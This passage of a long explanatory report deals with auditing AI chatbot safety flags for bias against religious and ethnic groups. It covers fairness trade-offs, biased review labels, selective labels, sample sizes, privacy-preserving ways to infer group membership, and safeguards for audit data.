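The second explanation requires such a large difference in prevalence because more than nine in ten of group A's flags are mistakes. Correct flags are so few that they would have to increase many times over to double the total. A company that attributes a flag-rate ratio of 1.9 to real risk alone is therefore claiming that group B is much more than twice as dangerous.

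The last column shows how the company could choose between the explanations. It could investigate the 208 people and count how many were dangerous, as long as it judged both groups fairly.

### What must differ when prevalence differs

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that Black and white defendants rated high-risk were equally likely to reoffend.

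Both statements were correct, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why. If *p* is the prevalence in a group, then:

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × detection rate

If a flag has the same precision and the same detection rate in two groups, the group with the higher prevalence must have the higher false positive rate. In the Florida records that ProPublica used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, so precision, detection rate and false positive rate could not all be equal across the two groups.

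Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated in each group, dangerous people get the same average score in both groups, and harmless people get the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if prevalence is equal or the score predicts perfectly, and they can hold approximately only if one of those is approximately true. The proof applies to any method of producing the score, so replacing the software with human experts would not avoid the problem.

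A high score is a probability, so some of the people who receive one are harmless. If group B really contains more dangerous people, a calibrated system gives high scores to more of the group's members, including more harmless ones.

When prevalence differs between groups, any system a company builds will look unfair by at least one measure. But this excuses only a gap of a certain size. If a risk is rare, and precision and detection are equal across groups, then by Chouldechova's formula the ratio of the groups' false positive rates almost exactly equals the ratio of their prevalences. So a company that uses this defence for a false positive rate twice as high in one group has to show that the risk is about twice as common there. If prevalence is equal, as in the original example, the theorems don't force any gap.

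Which measure matters most to the company depends on what happens after a flag. Chouldechova showed that if everyone rated high-risk receives the same penalty, the average extra penalty for harmless members of one group, compared with harmless members of another, is the penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. The false positive rate is therefore the main measure for bans and referrals, while the detection rate matters more for helpline messages.

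### Who decides whether a flag was right

To calculate precision, someone has to decide which flagged people were dangerous. A company will usually rely on its reviewers, but a reviewer's verdict is an opinion about a transcript. If the software wrongly flags messages because of their dialect, and the dialect also sounds threatening to the reviewer, the reviewer will confirm the mistake.

Suppose reviewers identify all eight dangerous people in group B but also wrongly uphold half of the 200 mistaken flags. The company would record 108 correct flags out of 208, a precision of 52%. These figures would match the second explanation exactly, and the company would conclude that group B was 13.5 times as dangerous as group A.

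A company can test an algorithm for bias more easily when it can see the outcomes the algorithm is supposed to predict. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (Yu and Saint-Jacques, 2022) tests two of LinkedIn's recommendation algorithms for gender bias. One notifies people about new jobs, and LinkedIn can see whether they apply and whether a recruiter shows interest. Those responses may be biased, but they are what the algorithm is supposed to predict. A flagging system is supposed to predict violence, which a reviewer almost never sees.

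Using later arrests instead of verdicts would make the comparison reflect police decisions too. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, cite surveys in which white Americans were at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, though Black Americans were more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. The researchers found less evidence of a mismatch between offending and arrests for violent crime.

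One proposed test is to ask how many wrong labels would overturn a finding. COMPAS looked well calibrated in the Florida data, but that result would have changed if just 20 white defendants with a score of 8 out of 10 had reoffended without being caught.

The same check works on the invented company. If reviewers had wrongly dismissed eight dangerous people in group B, its true precision would be 7.7%, about the same as group A's. But its false positive rate would barely move, from 0.020% to 0.019%. Reviewers would have to have wrongly dismissed about 100 dangerous people for the rate to fall to group A's 0.010%. When most flags are mistakes, a gap in false positive rates is therefore much better evidence than a gap in precision, which a few reviewer errors could explain.

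More observational data can't show whether reviewers are biased. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* notes that such data can't distinguish biased labels from real group differences, and that telling them apart may take a planned experiment. A company could give reviewers the same conversation in two dialects and compare their verdicts.

### What the company never sees

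A company that investigates only flagged users learns nothing about the dangerous users it missed. In the example, it would discover 80 dangerous people, all of them flagged, and calculate a detection rate of 100% in both groups. It would still calculate 100% if the software had missed nine out of ten dangerous people in group B.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a decision system come from that same system. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) connects this problem to verification bias, which medical researchers have studied since at least 1983. For example, doctors recommend a biopsy for prostate cancer only if a blood test is above some level, so they know little about how many men below that level have cancer.

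Statistical corrections exist, but they need some data on people below the threshold. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact answers by assuming that the recorded information fully explains which cases were checked, and that every kind of case had some chance of being checked. A company that never looks at unflagged users fails the second condition. The simulation study *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* tested corrections when the test misses few people and found them inadequate. This problem may apply to the example, where the software misses two people in group B.

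Acting on a flag can also change the outcome. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes software that warns doctors when a patient with sepsis is about to have a dangerous drop in blood pressure. If the doctors give fluids in time, the patient's blood pressure stays up, and the correct warning looks like a false alarm in the records.

If police visits stop four of the eight dangerous people in group B, the records will show four correct flags out of 208, a precision of 1.9%. If the company's only response to dangerous people in group A is to ban their accounts, and this stops nobody, group A's recorded precision will stay at 7.4%. The apparent gap would be 5.5 percentage points instead of 3.6, so about a third of it would come from what the company did after the flag.

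The records can also make a flag look more accurate than it was. When the police charge someone with making a written threat, as in the Florida case involving Claude, a company may count the referral as correct, although nobody knows whether the person would have acted. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can keep its measured accuracy after deployment while making people worse off, and that a drop in measured performance can be a sign that the model is helping people.

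*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) proposes measuring fairness against what would have happened without the intervention. It proves that a system that is fair by the usual measures is also fair by these counterfactual measures only under strong conditions, which are unlikely to hold in general. Estimating what would have happened requires data on similar people who received no intervention. A company might find such people when the intervention is a helpline message, but it could hardly leave credible threats unreported to create a comparison group for referrals.

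### How an average can mislead

An outcome test compares how often decisions about each group turn out to be right. The economist Gary Becker proposed it in the 1950s for lending. If flags on group B are right less often than flags on group A, the company seems to be flagging group B on weaker evidence.

That conclusion can be wrong even if every outcome is known. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, give an example about police searches. Some white drivers have a 1% chance of carrying contraband and the others have a 75% chance. For Black drivers the chances are 1% and 50%. Officers search everyone whose chance is at least 10%, so they find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of Black drivers. By the test, Black drivers appear to face a lower bar, but the bar is the same. The rates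 differ because the white drivers who are searched are further above the bar, which is the infra-marginality problem.

The outcome test can also miss a lower bar for searching one group. In Raleigh, North Carolina, police searched 4% of the Black drivers they stopped and 2% of the white drivers. They found contraband in 16% of the searches of Black drivers and 13% of the searches of white drivers, so by the outcome test they were harder on white drivers. Simoiu and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the bar and found that officers searched Black drivers when the chance of contraband reached 6%, and white drivers when it reached 9%. The model depends on assumptions about how risk varies within each group, but they note that Black drivers were more likely to have contraband in plain view, which would explain why searches of them succeeded more often.

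It is safer to use the outcome test together with the flag-rate ratio. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) proved that if a group is searched more often and those searches succeed less often, the group is being searched on weaker suspicion. The proof assumes, roughly, that guilty and innocent people are about as easy to tell apart in each group. In data on 2.8 million police stops in California, the combined test indicated discrimination against Black people at 33 of 56 agencies and against Hispanic people at 32.

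Group B in the example meets both conditions, with more flags and lower precision. But the assumption is doubtful for chatbots, because the filters in earlier tests were much less accurate on some dialects and languages than on others. A classifier that can't interpret a dialect may flag harmless people at a high rate even if the company applies the same threshold to everyone. These people are still worse off, but the remedy would be a better classifier.

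AI companies have an advantage over researchers who study the police, because they know their own thresholds. A company that flags users at 80 could investigate only those who scored between 80 and 82. They all only just qualified for a flag, so differences further up the scale can't distort the comparison. If the flags in this band are right less often for group B, the score overstates that group's risk near the threshold. The drawback is that the band contains even fewer people.

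### How few cases are too few

Suppose a group makes up 10% of users and OpenAI refers all groups at the same rate. Of the company's 200 or so referrals in a quarter, an average of 20 would concern the group, but chance alone would produce anywhere from 12 to 28 in about 95% of quarters. At 28 referrals, the group's referral rate would be about 1.5 times that of other users, so a ratio between 1 and 1.5 in a single quarter can't be distinguished from chance.

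Such a result also does not show that the company is treating the group fairly. If 24 of the 200 referrals concerned the group, the observed ratio would be 1.2, but the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.9. If the true ratio were 1.5, an analysis of one quarter's figures would miss it about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting a true ratio of 1.5 would require about 420 referrals. The same chance of detecting a ratio of 1.2 would require about 2,400, or three years of referrals at the current rate.

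Smaller groups are even harder to assess. For a group that is 1% of users, the company would need to see at least six referrals, three times the expected two. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates such limits and warns that with only a few cases, even a very large gap may not be statistically conclusive.

Precision needs more data than a flag-rate ratio does. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give formulas for planning an audit. For equal samples from two groups, an 80% chance of detecting a gap, and the usual 5% risk of a false finding, the number needed from each group is:

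*n* = 7.85 × (*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)) ÷ (*a* − *b*)²

Here *a* and *b* are the two groups' precisions. For 7.4% and 3.8%, the formula gives a required sample of about 650 flagged people from each group, but group B has only 208. Even if the company investigated all 1,180 flagged people and judged every one correctly, it would have only about a 60% chance of detecting the gap.

An ordinary significance test assumes that the groups are treated equally unless the data show otherwise, so a company with little data will usually pass. Singh and colleagues suggest that internal audits could reverse this assumption and require the company to show that any gap is smaller than a limit set in advance. A company with 200 referrals would often fail this test because it has too little data, but it could no longer present that lack of data as evidence of fairness.

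### Where to measure

Because flags are more common than referrals, an audit can detect a gap among flags that it would miss among referrals. In the example, group B would receive about 118 of the 1,180 flags by chance, give or take 20. It received 208, which is far outside that range.

Measuring only the last step can also hide what happened earlier. Suppose the invented company's reviewers work through the flags with these results.

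| Stage | Group A | Group B | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by software | 972 | 208 | 1.9 |
| Account banned after review | 270 | 60 | 2.0 |
| Referred to the police | 90 | 10 | 1.0 |

The two groups appear to be treated equally at the referral stage, but members of group B have had strangers read their chats, and lost their accounts, about twice as often as members of group A. An audit should therefore calculate the ratio between the groups at every stage: the distribution of scores, the flags, the reviewers' decisions, the bans and the referrals. It should also record how many people had their accounts restored on appeal. Auditors need to know or estimate who belongs to which group, and errors in those estimates can distort the ratios.

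Al Hasan and Biswas found that some groups' refusal rates were inflated because those groups appeared more often in toxic prompts. Correcting for this changed the rates by up to 2.16 percentage points. A company could similarly compare flag rates among people discussing the same subject. It should not adjust for anything the suspected bias may have affected, such as the classifier's severity rating, because doing so could hide the bias.

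To measure the detection rate, the company has to examine some accounts it did not flag. A simple random sample won't work for a very rare risk. The software in the example misses 20 dangerous people among almost ten million unflagged users, so a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 2% chance of including any of them.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a more efficient method that the image-sharing site Pinterest uses every day. Posts with high risk scores are more likely to be sampled, but every post has some chance. Each sampled post is then weighted by the inverse of that chance, so a post with a 1 in 50 chance counts as 50 posts. A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Wei and colleagues tested a related method on toxic comments and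 found it could halve the number of comments people had to label.

Labelling mistakes become a serious problem when the risk is rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of posts break a rule and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless posts, about half of the apparent violations are false. For a risk of 1 in 100,000, the same error rate would produce about 100 false cases for every real one. If reviewers wrongly judged 0.1% of harmless people in group A and 0.2% in group B to be dangerous, the company would conclude that group B was about twice as dangerous, even though the real risk was the same in both groups.

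Pinterest can correct for this when it knows the labeller's error rates:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

Here *f* is the labeller's false positive rate and *r* is its detection rate. To compare groups, the company would have to measure both rates separately in each group. At 1 in 100,000, it would have to know *f* to within a few people per million, which is hardly realistic for judgements about intent.

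Sampling unflagged accounts is therefore unlikely to show reliably how common planned attacks are in each group. It is more useful for common risks, such as distress, and for finding messages that the software can't read. A company could run sampled chats through a second classifier, built with speakers of the relevant dialect, and send reviewers only the chats on which the two classifiers disagree, plus a small random share of the rest. This would limit how many private conversations strangers read to check the system.

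## How to audit flags without knowing users' religion or ethnicity

The calculations for groups A and B assumed that the company knew each user's group. An AI company usually doesn't, because it has no reason to ask about religion or ethnicity when people sign up, and the law limits what it may do with the answers. It can still check its flags for bias, using methods that range from some that need no information about real users to others that produce a list of what each user probably believes. The table lists these methods from least to most intrusive.

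| Method | What it detects | What it misses | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched-pair tests on invented messages | A marker that raises the score by itself | How often real users write such messages; markers nobody thought to test | Nothing about real users |
| Invented accounts | Effects of a long history, login country or payment method | Combinations the testers didn't build | Nothing about real users |
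| Comparison by language or dialect | Higher flag rates for one way of writing | Groups that write like everyone else | Little for a language; a dialect label hints at ethnicity |
| Comparison by region | Rules or models that treat places differently | Minorities who live among the majority | Location, which the company usually has already |
| Voluntary survey with encrypted answers | Gaps between groups as people describe themselves | People who don't answer | Individual answers, if the organisations holding them collude |
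| Inference from names and places | Approximate gaps across many users | People whose names or addresses mislead | A probable religion or ethnicity for each person, often wrong |
| Recorded traits | Gaps, with the least labelling error | People with no record | A mostly correct list |

### Invented messages and accounts

In a matched-pair test, an auditor might score "Ramadan starts tomorrow and I'm dreading the first fast" and then the same sentence with "Lent" in place of "Ramadan". If the version that refers to Islam scores higher across hundreds of such pairs, that reference must be raising the score, because nothing else changed. Comparisons between real users can't establish a cause this directly.

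The auditor should compare scores as well as flags. The invented company wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless users in group A and 0.02% in group B, so even 100,000 harmless test accounts per group would produce only about 10 flags for A and 20 for B. A difference in average scores would show up with far fewer accounts. Some of the test messages should score just below the threshold, where a few extra points would lead to a flag.

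Both messages in a pair have to mean the same thing. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to rewrite prompts in dialect, then had another model translate every prompt back into standard English. The translations differed negligibly from the originals on two toxicity scorers and a measure of meaning. This check would catch a rewrite that made a harmless request harmful, but it might miss added slang, which the translation back could remove.

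Haq and Saldías changed their prompts as little as possible and checked their dialect instructions against linguistic descriptions. They accept that native speakers would write more natural prompts, but argue that writing freely would also change each prompt's difficulty. A company could use controlled pairs to find a cause, and messages from native speakers to see whether it matters in ordinary writing. It should also test several markers for each group, including stated identity and dialect.

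An auditor can't use single messages to test a flag that depends on weeks of conversation or on account details. The auditor can instead create pairs of fake accounts, such as two for chemistry students who ask the same questions over a month, one from Leeds and the other from Lahore. If reviewers know which accounts are fake, they may judge those accounts more carefully than usual. If they don't know, someone has to stop any referral of a fake account before it reaches the police.

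### Real conversations with the name changed

OpenAI ran a matched-pair test on 1.1 million real prompts, mostly from ChatGPT users (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*). The team generated answers to each prompt as if the user had different first names, typical of women or men and of Asian, Black, Hispanic or white Americans. GPT-4o, which wasn't told which name had produced which answer, then judged whether giving one answer to one group and the other answer to the other group would reinforce a harmful stereotype. The team subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes to cancel out random variation.

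For random prompts, the newer models produced harmful gender stereotypes in less than 0.1% of pairs of answers. The rate was higher for open-ended requests and exceeded 2% when people asked the older GPT-3.5 Turbo for a story. The team found no significant difference in the quality of answers by gender or race.

The results on racial stereotypes are less certain. GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.86 with human ratings for gender, but only 0.67 for comparisons between Black and white users and 0.34 for comparisons between Hispanic and white users. If a company uses a model to judge whether flags are fair, it should check that model against human judgements for each group separately.

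The study examined answers rather than flags and did not cover religion, but its method could work even better for flags. Eloundou and colleagues replayed only the first message of each chat, because a different answer could have changed what the user wrote next. A classifier that scores a finished conversation doesn't have this problem, so the company can change the name throughout and score the whole conversation again.

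Suppose a company checks 100,000 stored conversations under each of two user names, changing nothing else, and 90 conversations get a flag under one name but not the other. If the name made no difference, each name would get between 36 and 54 of those 90 flags in about 95% of tests. A split of 60 to 30 would therefore be strong evidence of bias.

A test of names can't detect bias against what people write about or how they write, as Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge. A company that passed this test could still be flagging prayers and dialects unfairly. ChatGPT also had access to the user's name in only about 15% of chats at the time.

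### Comparing languages and topics

A company can check how its flags affect real users by grouping conversations instead of people. The simplest way is to compare flag rates by language, as BSR did for Meta's Arabic and Hebrew posts. The company could also group conversations by dialect using a detector, though that comes close to guessing users' ethnicity. A gap in flag rates could reflect real differences in what people write, so the company needs a second judgement of the same conversations.

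Anthropic made a comparison of this kind with a tool called Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). Claude summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The software groups similar summaries, discards groups that are too small, and has Claude describe each remaining group. Staff read the descriptions rather than the conversations. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

To check Anthropic's safety classifiers, the team had a model rate a random sample of conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. They then compared the average rating for each group of conversations with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71. When a group had many flags but a low rating, the flags were probably false alarms. These groups included requests for help with job applications, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics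 of Dungeons & Dragons characters. The personal details in CVs may have triggered the classifiers because they resemble those in attempts to track someone.

Auditors using this method don't have to suspect a topic in advance. The same comparison could show, without identifying any user as Muslim, that the classifiers often flag harmless questions about topics such as Islamic funerals. None of the false alarms that Tamkin and colleagues list involves religion or dialect.

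The method has a serious weakness for this purpose because the team treated the model's ratings as the truth. Like a human reviewer, a model can misread a dialect in the same way the classifiers do, so speakers of the dialect would have to check some of the ratings. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio may misinterpret slang and isn't useful for finding rare behaviour.

Outsiders can now use the tool, which Anthropic has renamed Anthropic Insights. In a pilot that Anthropic (2026) described in August, three research teams designed their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations, and received only the aggregated results. None of them studied flags, but the pilot shows that an outside auditor could study them without reading anyone's chats. But a badly worded question can put conversations in the wrong category, and such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the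 conversations.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the descriptions tend to overstate harm and can't show how common it is. If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one each time. Anthropic recommends fixed categories for counting, so an auditor might ask whether a conversation discusses religious practice and allow only "yes", "no" or "unclear" as answers.

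Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed. In *CLIOPATRA*, however, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio by planting conversations among those it analysed, and extracted medical details from up to 65% of the invented chats they targeted. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort. Annamalai and colleagues reply that giving outside researchers access makes the attack more feasible, and that only formal mathematical guarantees of privacy would be enough.

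The attacker needs to see the results, so an audit that stays inside the company carries less of this risk. But when Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can link the results to accounts. An audit of flags doesn't need to link results to accounts, and it should keep both protections.

### Comparing regions

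Comparing flag rates by region would reveal a rule like the lower threshold that Meta reportedly set for comments from the Palestinian territories. The comparison works poorly for minorities who live among the majority. Suppose group B makes up 30% of users in one region and 5% in another. With the flag rates from the earlier example, 0.0208% for group B and 0.0108% for group A, the regions' overall rates would be 0.0138% and 0.0113%. The rates differ by a factor of 1.9 between the groups but only 1.2 between the regions. A small difference in what people in each region talk about could hide the regional gap or create a similar one.

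Smaller areas would give a clearer result, because some neighbourhoods consist almost entirely of one group. But they would also bring the company closer to identifying individuals. Clio does not support analysis by geography, and Tamkin and colleagues list this limit among its protections against misuse.

### Asking users and encrypting the answers

A company can ask a sample of users about their religion or ethnicity without learning any individual's answer. In a simple version, the user's device records 1 if the user is Muslim and 0 otherwise, then splits that value into two numbers that add up to it. The device sends one number to a university and the other to a charity. Three flagged users might give these results:

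| Flagged user | Answer | University's number | Charity's number |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 57 | −56 |
| Second | 0 | −20 | 20 |
| Third | 1 | 8 | −7 |
| Total | 2 | 45 | −43 |

The AI company gives both organisations code numbers for the flagged users. Each organisation adds up its own column and returns only the total. Since 45 − 43 = 2, the company learns that two of the three are Muslim, but not which two. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps round like a clock, so one number alone reveals nothing. The protection fails if the university and the charity combine their numbers or let the company request the total for a single person.

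In 2022, Meta announced a survey along these lines for Instagram users. The polling company YouGov would ask the questions, and outside institutions would hold the encrypted pieces of the answers.

Flags are so rare that a random survey of 100,000 of the invented company's users would include only about 12 flagged people. The company would need to invite all the flagged users and a random sample of the others, without revealing who had been flagged. People who fear surveillance may not answer, and unfair flagging can cause that fear. If 20% of people respond in general, but only 10% of the flagged people in group B do, the true ratio of 1.9 will appear as about 1.0.

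### Guessing from names and places

The best example of an audit without recorded traits concerns American taxes. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) chooses whose tax returns to audit without knowing anyone's race. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, examined 148 million returns for 2014, of which the IRS had audited about 780,000. They estimated each taxpayer's chance of being Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood:

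P(Black | name and place) ∝ P(Black) × P(first name | Black) × P(surname | Black) × P(place | Black)

They did the same calculation for non-Black taxpayers and scaled the two results to add up to 1. The formula assumes that name and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race. The team concedes this is probably untrue, but the estimates came reasonably close to people's actual race when checked against voter records. Using neighbourhood alone gave similar results.

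They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The range comes from two ways of using each taxpayer's estimated probability of being Black. In the first, someone with a 30% probability counts as 0.3 of a Black taxpayer and 0.7 of a non-Black one. This gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. In the second, they fitted a straight line relating the audit rate to the probability of being Black, then read off the rates at 0% and 100%. This gave a gap of 1.34 points.

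The first estimate is too low if Black taxpayers face more audits than other taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black. The second is too high if, among taxpayers of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability face more audits, perhaps because they live in poorer areas. If both conditions hold, the real gap lies between the two estimates. Elzayn and colleagues found that both held overall among about 2.5 million North Carolina taxpayers whose race appeared in voter records.

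The researchers also traced much of the gap to a policy choice. The gap was largest among people claiming a tax credit for workers on low and middle incomes, and it remained when the researchers compared claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts. IRS software focused on wrongly claimed credits. If it had prioritized the largest total underpayments instead, the IRS would have audited Black claimants at a lower rate than others. The researchers could work this out because the IRS also audits some taxpayers at random, which shows what it would have found among people it didn't select. An AI company that investigates only flagged users has no equivalent data.

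An AI company would also find it harder to guess users' religion or ethnicity. It may have a billing name and address for subscribers but little for people who use the free service. The US census does not ask about religion, so for that trait the company would lack one of the main inputs to the tax study.

### What wrong guesses do to the ratio

Suppose the invented company guesses which users belong to group B. It correctly identifies 70% of group B but also wrongly places 5% of group A in it. Its guessed group B then contains 700,000 real members and 450,000 members of group A. Its guessed group A contains 8,550,000 real members and the other 300,000 members of group B.

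If the guesses are unrelated to the flags except through group membership, the guessed group B contains 70% of group B's 208 flags and 5% of group A's 972, or 194 in total. The guessed group A has the other 986. The company calculates:

(194 ÷ 1,150,000) ÷ (986 ÷ 8,850,000) ≈ 1.5

The true ratio is 1.9, so the wrong guesses have hidden nearly half of the excess. The company can correct for this if it knows how often it guesses wrong. About 60.9% of the users guessed to be in group B belong to it, as do 3.4% of those guessed to be in group A. The measured difference in flag rates is therefore 0.609 − 0.034 = 0.575 of the true difference, so the company can divide the measured difference by 0.575 to recover the true one.

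The company can also overstate the gap if it guesses people's group from how they write. Suppose it labels everyone who writes in a certain dialect as group B, which again covers 70% of group B and 5% of group A. The classifier reacts to the same dialect, so it flags 0.0254% of the people who use it and 0.0100% of everyone else, whichever group they belong to. The true flag rates for the two groups are the same as before, with a ratio of 1.9. But the company finds a ratio of 2.5, because it has in effect sorted people by the feature that triggers the flags. Dividing the difference by 0.575 would raise the ratio further, to 3.9.

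| What the extra flags depend on | True ratio | Ratio between guessed groups | Range from the tax study's two estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership of group B, whether guessed or not | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 to 1.9 |
| Writing in the dialect, whatever the group | 1.9 | 2.5 | 1.9 to 3.9 |

The tax study's method gives a range that includes the true ratio in both cases, but the true ratio is at the low end in one case and the high end in the other. A company that didn't know which case it was in could say only that the ratio was probably between 1.3 and 3.9. The true value can also fall outside the range. Among taxpayers who didn't claim the credit, Elzayn and colleagues found that the real gap in North Carolina was slightly larger than the higher estimate.

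To avoid the second error, the company should guess users' ethnicity from information the classifier doesn't use, such as billing names, and check the guesses against a small survey. The figure of 2.5 is still useful if the company reports it as the ratio for people who write in the dialect rather than for an ethnic group.

### Labels from an outside partner

Airbnb has used an outside organisation since 2020 to label guests by perceived race. It wanted to know whether hosts turned away guests they took to be Black more often than those they took to be white. *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) describes how Airbnb designed the system so that its own staff could not look up anyone's label.

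Airbnb first counts how many of each guest's requests hosts accepted and rejected. It then adjusts the counts so that every row matches at least one other. In the team's example, two guests each had one acceptance, but one had one rejection and the other had two, so both rows become one acceptance and 1.5 rejections. Airbnb removes a guest with eleven acceptances because that row is too distinctive. It sends profile photos and first names to a research partner, whose staff record the race they perceive. One-way encryption stops Airbnb from matching the returned labels to accounts. The system then changes some labels so that no set of matching rows contains only one race, since otherwise anyone who knew a guest's counts could work out the label.

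Basu and colleagues calculated that the blurring would raise the smallest gap Airbnb could detect by 0–20%, which a larger sample could offset. A follow-up paper from October 2025, *Measuring Data Quality for Project Lighthouse* (Bloomston, Burke and colleagues), scores how closely each column's blurred figures match the originals, without using race labels. In the same small example, the correlation between the original and blurred figures is 1.00 for acceptances but 0.58 for rejections. An analyst would know not to rely on the rejection figures, and can also use the scores to limit how much data goes into a study.

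An AI company could copy the separation between the labels and the accounts, but blurring suits flags less well. Flagged users are rare, so a system that removes unusual rows could remove the people the audit is about. The company could avoid this by including little in each row besides the flag. Without photos, the partner would also have to label people from their names alone, and a name is a weaker guide to religion than a photo is to how a host perceives someone's race.

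### Recorded traits

Having a record of users' religion or ethnicity removes most of the guesswork from an audit. A company could ask for religion at sign-up, match users to official records, or search old chats for people who have mentioned their faith. Searching chats is the most intrusive of these because people gave the information for another purpose. It would also find mainly users who talk about religion, who might be the ones a biased classifier already flags most.

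Elzayn and colleagues used recorded race only to check their guesses. Officials in the Treasury's tax policy office matched taxpayers to voter records in a separate, restricted environment, left out information on voting and party, and gave the rest of the team anonymised results. About 47% of the records had a unique match. A small, guarded sample like this can show how often the guesses are wrong without requiring a permanent record of every user's religion.

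### The case against auditing, and the case for it

An audit that labels users creates a list that thieves could steal, a government could demand and later managers could use for advertising. In the worked example, 450,000 of the 1,150,000 people labelled as group B, or 39%, don't belong to it. A government looking for members of the group would treat these people the same as actual members. Some people would also be offended to learn that a company had guessed their religion from their surname, even if the aim was to protect them.

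Supporters of auditing can reply that AI companies already hold more revealing information in users' conversations, which a government with access could search for prayers. Basu and colleagues set a sensible standard: stolen audit data should not make it much easier to target people by race on a large scale than the names and photos already do. Invented messages easily meet that standard, but a permanent religion field does not, because it would let someone find users by religion with a single query instead of searching millions of chats.

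Companies also have selfish reasons not to audit their flags. If an audit finds a gap between groups, the result can be used in a lawsuit or make headlines. Facebook's managers reportedly stopped the research on Instagram's removal rules after it found such a gap. A company under pressure to audit may choose a test it expects to pass, such as swapping identity words, which failed to reveal Google's false flags on texts about Muslims.

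The tax study is the best evidence that a company can't make its flags fair just by not collecting data on users' religion or ethnicity. The IRS did not use race to choose whom to audit, yet it audited Black taxpayers far more often than others, and nobody could measure the gap or find its cause until researchers estimated taxpayers' race.

How intrusive an audit should be depends on what can happen to someone who is flagged. Bans and police referrals are serious enough to justify labelling a limited sample of users. For any flag, the company should start with invented messages and a comparison by language, which have little effect on users' privacy. If those tests find a bias, the company can start to fix it without labelling anyone. If they find nothing, there could still be bias related to dialect, religion or account history, which is a reason to run more intrusive tests.

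### Safeguards

The company should label as few people as possible. The number of flagged users limits how precisely it can measure the ratio, so it gains little from labelling everyone else. If it correctly labelled all 1,180 flagged users and a random 10,000 of the others, the 95% range around the ratio of 1.9 would run from about 1.6 to 2.3. Labelling all ten million users would narrow that range only to 1.7 to 2.2.

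That smaller list is more dangerous for the people on it, because it shows both that they are suspected of violence and what their religion probably is. The staff who assign the labels should not know who was flagged, and the staff who handle flags should never receive the labels. Using an outside partner makes this separation easier to trust, as long as the company can't undo it.

The audit should release only totals, but even totals can reveal information about individuals. In an example from Anthropic, users' frustration was low in 70 of 100 conversations and medium in 29. A reader can work out that the remaining conversation showed high frustration, even if the report leaves that category out. A company auditing its flags should therefore combine small categories instead of just hiding them. Anthropic's privacy rules also cover disclosures about small groups, such as one local congregation,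 even when nobody can tell which member a fact concerns.

The company should delete the labels on a fixed date. Nobody can recheck the result afterwards, so an independent auditor should repeat the calculation before the deletion. The company can keep the code, the totals and the measured error rates.

A ban on reusing the audit's labels should cover advertising, investigations of individual users and the training of the classifiers that produce the flags. If the labels were used in that training, the software could learn to predict users' religion directly. The company's future leaders could break a promise not to reuse the labels, so it is safer for an outside partner to hold the key that links labels to accounts, and to destroy it when the audit ends.

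## What discrimination and privacy law require

Suppose a chatbot company's radicalization software flags harmless Muslim users twice as often as other harmless users. The software has no field for religion, but it reacts to devotional phrases that were common in the militant propaganda in its training data. Nobody at the company intended this. After the software flags a Muslim nurse who writes prayers in her chats, the company closes her paid account and gives her details to the police. Whether the company has broken the law depends largely on where she lives.

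The nurse's case looks more like indirect discrimination (disparate impact in US law) than direct discrimination (disparate treatment), because nobody set out to treat her worse for being Muslim. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage without adequate justification.

| Law | Covers religion? | Is an unintended effect enough? | Reaches a chatbot account? |
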